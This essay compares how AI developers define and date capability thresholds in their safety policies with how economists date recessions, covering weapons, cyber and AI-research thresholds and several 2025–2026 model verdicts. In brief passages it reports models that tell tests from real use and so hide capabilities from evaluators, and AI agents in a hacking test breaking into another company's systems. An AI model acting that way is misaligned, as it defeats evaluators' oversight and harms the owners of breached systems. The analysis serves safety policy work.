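# Dating and defining AI capability thresholds with methods from recession and crisis dating

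## What does it mean to date an AI capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, stated in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models have built safety policies around such thresholds since late 2023, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish similar policies. Dating a threshold means establishing when a model reached it. The task resembles deciding in which month a recession began, which economists have worked on since the 1920s using statistics that arrive late and often conflict.

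### One commitment and what it leaves open

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example. The commitment applies if an AI model can advise a malicious actor so well that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

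Many people could agree to that and still disagree about whether a particular model had met the condition. Karnofsky's footnotes narrow the condition somewhat. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. More than 10 percent is given as an example of a "substantial chance." Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but gives Covid-19 as one reference point.

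Even if every number were filled in, nobody could run the test, because it would require novices to build and release a real weapon. The Carnegie Endowment paper lists substitutes in descending order of cost: laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI, and plain question-and-answer tests. The cheaper tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but a model that passes them may not have reached it.

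An operational definition closes such gaps by stating what is measured, the cut-off, the period, the data and who decides. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to one for cyberattacks. Its lowest threshold uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model crosses the threshold when its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero.

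| Part of the definition | Weapons advice (Carnegie Endowment) | Network attack (Anterola and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | A novice's chance of success with the model's help | Completed runs of a 32-step simulated attack |
| Cut-off | "Substantial", for instance above 10 percent | Lower confidence bound above zero |
| Period or budget | Six months for the actor, none given for the test | 100 million tokens (units of text), with the number of trials fixed beforehand |
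| Data | Substitute tests of varying difficulty | Results from one fixed test set-up |
| Who decides | The developer at first, later auditors and regulators | Outside testers in part, but no body can enforce the result |

The definition should include the token budget because the success rate on this test keeps rising as the budget grows. A model that fails all ten runs at 100 million tokens might finish the attack with more, so a threshold without a stated budget is ambiguous.

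The proposal's flaw is its cut-off. Anterola and colleagues did not want one lucky run to decide the verdict, so they based the rule on the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is roughly the lowest true success rate that is plausible given the results. The rule requires only that this bound exceed zero. For one success in *n* trials, the bound is 1 − (1 − α/2)^(1/*n*), where α is the error rate that the tester accepts. With ten trials and α at 5 percent, the bound is about 0.25 percent, so a single lucky run still triggers the rule. If the bound had to exceed 5 percent, a model would need three successes in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had two and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had six, so both models meet the rule as written, but only Mythos Preview meets the stricter one. The proposal avoids a figure like 5 percent because somebody would have to defend it. That is a fair point, but without such a figure,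 one run can decide the result.

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. Developers often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check, and California's law penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks. No existing institution can enforce a threshold shared by all companies.

### Where the idea came from

If-then commitments are promises to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or event is observed. Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the approach in 2023, and the first company policies followed late that year. In 2024 sixteen companies announced that they would write frameworks along similar lines. Part of the appeal was political, because people could support such a commitment whether they thought dangerous capabilities were imminent or remote. Those who thought them remote expected the commitment to require little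 beyond the testing.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for choosing capability thresholds, which he calls "tripwires". A good tripwire rests on a plausible way for the AI to cause harm, calls for precautions that take real preparation, might be reached fairly soon, and is specific enough to guide the design of tests. The harm must also involve a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He sketched six candidates, two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research. The AI research tripwire already has something of a statistical definition, because he measures the speed-up against the pace of 2022–2024.

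He also proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. An example is an AI walking an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in the world, but no practical test would remain that could show it, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act. The limit eval thus settles in advance who bears the burden of doubt. (Karnofsky disclosed in the same paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic.)

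In practice, deciding whether a model has reached a threshold has proved harder than deciding what should follow. Announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes do not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

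Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk in question was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which Karnofsky wrote after joining the company. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that everyone would see a model cross. This is a reason not to expect one decisive test, but it leaves room for a procedure for reaching a verdict from mixed evidence. Economists have had to build several such procedures.

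### Four tasks under one word

People who disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed tend to mix up four tasks: forecasting an event, detecting it in real time, dating it afterwards and classifying its severity. The tasks draw on different evidence, and a method that works for one can be useless for another.

A forecast concerns models that do not exist yet. For example, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing two higher thresholds within two years, which no test of a current model could confirm. Detection relies on the results available on the day of a decision. Anthropic's step in May 2025 is an example of detection, as are the cases that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which several developers strengthened safeguards during 2025 because they could not rule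 out that further testing would show a crossing. None of these developers established that a model had crossed a threshold, let alone when.

People who date an event can wait for fuller data. The committee that dates American recessions for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, does this deliberately. Frankel, in *What's in a Recession*, explains that many other observers already estimate the odds of a recession in real time, and that the committee's priority is "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive". According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee's announcements since 1980 have come between 4 and 21 months after the turning point.

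Severity is also a separate question from timing. The NBER has no category for depressions. It lists the contraction that began in 1929, widely seen as the worst in American history, by its peak and trough, just as it lists a mild one. AI developers tend to build severity into their thresholds by naming tiers, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", so a disagreement about when a model crossed a threshold easily turns into one about which tier it reached.

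An if-then commitment needs detection, because the safeguards must be in place before the model is released. The NBER's process would be too slow for that. Its committee's quickest call took four months, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. Dating is still useful, because measuring how often a detection rule goes wrong requires an agreed list of when the events happened. Economists can score a recession signal against the NBER's dates, but no such list exists for AI thresholds. A developer can therefore describe its tests as cautious and a critic can describe them as lax, and neither can check the claim against a record.

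Retrospective dating works when the definition is fixed before the event, even if the data come later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, shows the danger of writing the definition afterwards. It proposes holding today's models to commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour. It says that models have "done or nearly-done" everything on its list, but the list was written in hindsight, and "nearly" leaves the date of each crossing open.

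### False alarms and misses

A detection rule gives a false alarm when it signals an event that doesn't occur, and it has a miss when an event occurs without a signal. It can nearly always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Karnofsky's first paper allows such a trade through a "buffer", where the developer acts when tests suggest that the threshold is near and so accepts some false alarms to avoid misses.

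How large the buffer should be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and waiting risks *pM*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability passes 10 percent. If the two would be equally bad, it should wait for 50 percent. The formula is crude, since it assumes that the safeguards work and that *F* and *M* can be estimated. But it explains why two people can read the same test results, agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to act.

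In the AI case, a miss means that a developer releases a dangerous model, or stores it on poorly protected servers, without the safeguards meant for it. Some misses are permanent, because a developer cannot recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Misses can also come from measuring the wrong thing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

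A late signal counts as a miss until it arrives. OpenAI's policy includes a trigger for AI that speeds up its own development, which fires only after progress has run at five times its earlier pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace would occur before the trigger fired. The essay takes "several" to mean six months. Six months at five times the pace yields two and a half years' worth of progress, and the climb to that speed adds more, so the estimate is about right. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* would set the danger line lower, at a tripling of the lab's pace of software progress, with an early warning at a doubling. The lower line gives more time to respond but will cause more false alarms. The extra time may also be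 short, because the warning and the danger could arrive close together if progress accelerates suddenly.

False alarms cost money and delay useful products. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that they can lead to audits that are unduly burdensome for the real risk. They can also damage credibility. Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped work on ambiguous evidence would mostly look like it was "crying wolf". Bengio and colleagues say governments face the same problem, which they call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while acting late may leave society exposed.

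The harm done by a false alarm depends heavily on what crossing the threshold triggers, and a burdensome consequence gives whoever makes the measurement a reason to prefer a miss. Anthropic could activate its safeguards in 2025 without proof that the threshold had been crossed because, by its own account, the burden was reasonable. For higher thresholds, the consequences were more serious. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy set required safeguards for each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Declaring a higher threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capability. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. His testimony should be treated with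 some care because he was arguing for a looser policy, but it is also an insider's admission against the company's interest.

Anthropic responded by dropping its implied promise to pause unilaterally. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the condition whenever the condition is about to constrain it. Letting someone who does not bear the consequences decide whether the condition has been met would at least partly address both complaints.

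### Why economists are a useful comparison

The NBER defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Its committee can't observe a recession directly, so it infers one from several monthly series, including employment, real income, consumer spending, sales and industrial production. It has no fixed rule for weighting them, and they often disagree. For example, the committee dated the end of one recession to 2009, eight months before payroll employment stopped falling. An AI capability has to be inferred the same way, and its indicators disagree at least as much. In biological evidence collected by Anterola and colleagues, the best models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 22 percent for human experts. Yet in Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people plan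 a weapon, the measured gain rose from 1.82 times to 1.97 times, just short of a preset mark of 2, and the next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so that dip may be noise.

Three differences limit what economists' methods can do for AI. Recessions recur, so economists can develop a dating rule from past cases, but a given capability threshold may be crossed only once. Federal agencies publish most of the figures that the NBER uses, while much of the evidence about an AI model belongs to the company that sells it. Finally, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can hide a capability from evaluators. Economists don't have this problem, because an economy does not behave differently when it is being measured.

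Nobody appears to have published a scheme that applies recession and crisis dating to AI in full, with several indicators, a body that rules on them, dates, grades of severity and resulting safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds either. Anterola and colleagues supply one part of such a scheme for AI research, a procedure that quantifies progress, fixes a baseline trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* supplies another by following 12 economic series for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. It compares each series with a range simulated from its history up to 2019, and grades a reading at or above the 80th percentile as mild evidence and one at or above the 95th as strong. Two of the 12 currently count as strong,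 three as mild and seven as neutral, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of a takeoff. The tracker measures economic effects rather than model capabilities, has no dating committee and triggers no safeguards. From here on, any application of recession or crisis dating to an AI threshold is new unless an author is named for it.

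## How do AI developers define their thresholds now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all state their capability thresholds in prose, and most include no number to compare test results with. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The DeepMind wording below is from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), as quoted by Anterola and colleagues. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced that version in a post, which it updated in April 2026 when it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains.

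OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each domain. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In the table, "uplift" means the extra help a model gives an attacker, and a "zero-day exploit" is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
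| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. Upper: can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts in developing a novel weapon | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle alone | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
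| Cyberattack | None | High: automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: develops zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale |
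| AI research | Can replace the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: has the effect of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for "several months" | Has helped AI progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates |

### The missing parts

These thresholds leave out a lot as operational definitions, and the companies differ even on what to measure. OpenAI mostly describes what a model can do, while DeepMind's misuse thresholds describe how much harm would follow. Applying DeepMind's thresholds therefore requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and how much damage each would cause. Anterola and colleagues point out that, because of this difference, a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattack without reaching DeepMind's threshold.

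When the companies give figures for misuse, the figures mostly describe the harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition does not specify which score on which test would put a model over the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges this gap, writing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

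The date of a crossing also depends on the baseline a developer chooses. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a baseline in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A new model could add much more to what a 2021 search engine offered than to what a 2023 chatbot offered, so two developers could run the same trial on the same model and date the crossing differently.

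Each company also judges its own models, so a vague word in a threshold means what the company takes it to mean.

### "Significantly help"

Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on how one phrase is read, as with Anthropic's upper biological threshold. Until May 2026, this threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help of this kind if the phrase was taken at face value. It nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because such a literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. An outsider applying the published wording would therefore have dated the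 crossing to April 2026 or earlier, while Anthropic held that no crossing had occurred.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to take a weapon from design to release without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have to. Footnotes clarify most of the terms. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse. This is an improvement because people applying the threshold can now have the same kind of team in mind. But Anthropic still doesn't specify a test, and "functionally substitute" for an expert is open to some interpretation.

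Anthropic still uses the old phrase in its lower threshold, which covers non-novel weapons and is the basis for its current biological safeguards. The Opus 4.7 system card described that threshold, too, as hard to apply with confidence. OpenAI's "meaningful" and DeepMind's "severe scale" are similarly open to interpretation.

### OpenAI's leading and lagging indicators

OpenAI defines its Critical level for AI self-improvement by two indicators, either of which is enough. It calls one leading and the other lagging, terms economists use for indicators that turn before or after the economy does. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example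 of a generation in four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, would hardly count as leading by an economist's standards, because the agent would already be the dangerous capability and its arrival would give no advance warning. OpenAI's High level works better as a leading indicator. A model reaches it when its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI treats that as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate.

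How late the lagging indicator fires depends on the word "several". At five times the 2024 pace, each calendar month brings four extra months' worth of progress. After *m* months, the extra progress in years is

4*m* / 12 = *m* / 3.

Anterola and colleagues take "several" to mean three months, which gives one extra year of progress. They chose three partly to match OpenAI's threshold to Anthropic's, under which the pace doubles for a year and also adds one extra year of progress. The May 2026 essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* assumes six months, which gives two extra years. At four weeks per generation, a company would have produced about three new model generations in three months, or six in six months, before meeting the threshold.

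The essay contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two to support its objection that the indicator is triggered too late. On the three-month reading, both thresholds allow the same extra progress, which weakens the contrast. OpenAI's would still leave less time to react, because that progress would arrive in a quarter of the time. The essay's author also expects a company running at five times the old pace to soon reach ten or twenty times.

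The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how to tell whether two steps between models are equivalent. The essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast the algorithms used in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) become more efficient. The estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range, and this is one of the best-measured trends in the field. The author concludes that a fivefold speed-up lasting several months might fall within the measurement error. That slightly overstates the problem, because five is more than three and an error that affects both periods equally would cancel out in the comparison. Still, only a handful of models would appear in a few months, and much of the recent progress has come from later stages of training, which researchers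 measure less precisely.

The essay instead proposes that development should stop when METR's 50 percent time horizon reaches two months. This horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The author estimates that a good researcher needs two months to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The proposal specifies a quantity, a cut-off and an independent judge, which is more than OpenAI does. But METR's test was already running out of difficult tasks in May 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, so METR would need a new set before anyone could apply the rule.

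OpenAI did not reply in the comments under the essay. One commenter argued for stopping immediately instead of at a future line. The author agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future line was more politically acceptable.

### Crossed, or not ruled out

Test results often do not show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in May 2025 let a model keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the company could not show this, it had to strengthen the safeguards, even if it had not found the model to be dangerous.

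With Claude Opus 4, the company could not show this for the lower biological threshold, so it activated its stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and tighter security for the model's weights.

Anterola and colleagues list this as a threshold crossed, but note that the declaration was provisional and precautionary. For dating purposes, May 2025 therefore marks a decision about safeguards. The evidence stayed ambiguous afterwards, so nobody can say whether Claude Opus 4 or a successor crossed the threshold, or when.

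OpenAI has issued every kind of verdict under one framework. It found that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under the framework's current version, did not reach High in any domain. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached High in biology but treated the model as High. Then, in August 2026, OpenAI changed its verdict on a model called Astra from "not ruled out" to "crossed" in less than a month.

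On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI tightened the security around the model, extended its monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

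Unlike the ASL-3 activation, this case has a later finding against which to check the early alarm. By OpenAI's own account, the alarm was right. It came 25 days before the finding. The 7 August announcement dates the first conclusion to "last night", whereas OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates it to 7 August. Neither date establishes when the model acquired the ability, which must have been before the August tests detected it.

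OpenAI's evidence is strong, but the company still had to interpret the wording of its own threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published examples cover browsers and an operating system. OpenAI could have delayed the finding by arguing that these examples did not amount to "many", but it did not. Because the finding placed burdens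 on the company, there is little reason to suspect it of exaggerating.

OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. During August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run but continued smaller ones under stricter controls. It also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. It is therefore difficult to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused.

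One of Anthropic's thresholds removes the gap between the two verdicts, because failing to rule out the danger counts as a crossing. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, once it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. This wording makes the threshold easier to trigger, but assessors can still disagree about what is plausible.

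### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues use two April 2026 releases to show what difference a formal threshold makes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, but both models averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

Ten runs per model are too few to show which is more capable. If the models were equally capable, a gap at least that wide would still appear about 17 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. In an earlier report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Mythos Preview finished only three runs in ten.

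Broader comparisons also put the two models close together. MindStudio, a software vendor, gives the institute's scores on expert-level tasks as 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos. Anterola and colleagues give Mythos Preview 73 percent on expert-level hacking puzzles, so which model ranks higher may depend on the figures used. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting bugs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings made much the same point.

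The formal responses differed. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, which required safeguards under its framework. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. Its 2025 policy had described the danger but left the exact threshold for later, and the February 2026 rewrite removed the subject. The July 2026 version has no cyber threshold either.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had a functioning commitment, in which a result clearly crossed a condition the company had set beforehand. OpenAI's documents only partly support this. The High level for cyberattack contains no number, so two completed runs out of ten could not clearly cross it. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had also treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February, two months before GPT-5.5. GPT-5.3 Codex, the only OpenAI model from February in Anterola and colleagues' results, completed no runs.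 OpenAI therefore seems to have applied the level earlier and on broader grounds than the case study implies.

In practice, Anthropic imposed the tighter limits. It gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails and reserved less restricted versions for vetted defenders. A formal threshold thus did not predict which company would be more cautious. However, Anthropic's scaling policy set no condition for cyber capability that the company had to meet before widening access. At least some of the pressure against wider access came from the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Axios.

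### How far companies quantify their thresholds

The vagueness extends well beyond three companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

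The criterion most relevant to dating thresholds is whether a company defines how much risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25 percent on it. They tended to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues recommend that each company pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, so that when the danger sign reaches a set level, the safeguards must meet a set level too.

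They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best competitor's practice on every criterion. It would reach 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. Companies could improve their governance by copying one another, but they have much less to copy on thresholds because none of the twelve has written a good quantified one.

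These scores measure what companies have put in writing, which may differ from what they do, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades of accidents to learn from.

### Counting computation instead

The European Union's AI Act sets a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The rule specifies a quantity, a cut-off, a period (the whole of training),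 a source of data (the developer's records) and an authority to settle disputes.

Outsiders can often estimate the figure for themselves. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are essentially the model's weights. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released later that year, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion of its parameters for each one. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. The presumption covers the Llama model and leaves out a rival that was at least as capable.

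The link between computation and danger has probably weakened since. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. Computation used after training can also improve results, but it doesn't count towards a training total. In the simulated network attack, giving models 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59 percent. The total also doesn't show whether a model was trained on virology or only on translation.

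A computation threshold is more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is dangerous. From October 2024, for example, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of other improvements. An error in such a rule leads to an unnecessary round of tests or a late one, and developers still rely on the tests to establish what the model can do.

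## How does a committee decide when a recession began?

The economists on the committee that dates American recessions for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) study several statistics, decide whether a recession has occurred, and only then choose the month in which economic activity peaked. They do not use the simpler rule common in the press, under which a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces). That rule is as easy to apply as the European computation threshold, which tracks danger only loosely.

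### The definition and the evidence

The NBER defines a recession as a significant and widespread decline in economic activity that lasts more than a few months. The definition rests on three criteria, depth, diffusion and duration, and the committee attaches no number to any of them. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes the criteria as "somewhat interchangeable". A downturn must meet each one to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another.

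A recession in this sense is a time when activity is falling, not when it is low. The committee counts the five years after the trough of June 2009 as expansion, even though payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014. By convention the peak month belongs to the expansion and the trough month to the recession, so a recession with a peak in March and a trough in September lasts six months.

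The committee relies mainly on six monthly series. The last column below gives the month each one peaked, according to the data available in December 2008.

| Series | Weakness | Peak before the 2008 decline |
|---|---|---|
| Real personal income, excluding transfers such as government benefits | Only approximates output | December 2007 |
| Payroll employment, from a survey of employers | Counts people who are paid but not working | December 2007 |
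| Employment, from a survey of households | Noisier than the payroll figure | November 2007 |
| Real consumer spending | Usually falls little in a recession | No month given |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | Leaves out services and includes imported goods | June 2008 |
| Industrial production | Leaves out services and government | January 2008 |

The committee lists peak and trough quarters separately, and to choose them it also uses GDP and gross domestic income (GDI). GDP measures total spending and GDI measures the income that spending generates, so in principle they are equal. In practice they differ because statisticians estimate them from different data, and the committee gives them equal weight.

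The committee waits to announce a recession until it is confident that one has occurred. If activity began to rise immediately after the announcement, the committee would call that a new expansion and still count the recession.

### Why the weights are not fixed

In recent decades the committee has put the most weight on income and payroll employment, but it publishes no formula. The best argument for not having one is that a series can be informative in one recession and useless in the next. A formula written in 2019 would probably have discounted both consumer spending and new claims for unemployment benefits, which turned out to be informative in early 2020. Consumer spending is normally a poor guide because it accounts for little of the fall in GDP, but this time it accounted for a very large part, so the committee took it seriously. The committee also normally pays little attention to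 new claims, but in March 2020 they showed a collapse in the second half of the month that the employment surveys missed because those surveys cover the period around the 12th.

Similarly, a fixed formula would have kept counting Astra's perfect score on a hacking test after OpenAI began to worry that the model had seen the answers.

This flexibility prevents outsiders from reproducing or predicting the committee's decisions. The problem is current because Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports a gap between American output and labour-market measures. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and an upward revision to GDP maintained the gap. If employment fell while output kept growing, the committee's decision would depend on weights that it has never published.

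The approach goes back to *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946) by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, the NBER's first research director. They defined a business cycle as an expansion in many economic activities at about the same time, followed by a similarly widespread contraction. A full cycle lasted from just over one year to ten or twelve years.

*NBER Business Cycle Dating* (Romer and Romer, 2019) describes the fairly strict rules Burns and Mitchell used to identify cycles in a single series. A cycle had to last at least 15 months from peak to peak or from trough to trough, and its swing had to be at least as large as the smallest swing they confidently classed as a cycle. If a series flattened out at the top, they chose the last month of the plateau as the peak.

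For the economy as a whole, they relied more on judgment. They began with written accounts of business conditions, checked these against statistics, and chose an interval in which the turn had probably happened. To find the month, they compared when the more important series turned. They warned against taking the middle of the cluster of turning points, because some series regularly turn early, some turn late and some follow no pattern. The modern committee no longer uses the written accounts but otherwise works in much the same way.

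### The peak of December 2007

The committee met by conference call on 28 November 2008 and announced its decision on 1 December. It first had to decide whether the decline was large enough to be a recession. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), all the evidence except GDP confirmed that it was. GDP had fallen slightly in the last quarter of 2007, risen for two quarters and then fallen slightly again. GDI had peaked in the third quarter of 2007 and not regained that level.

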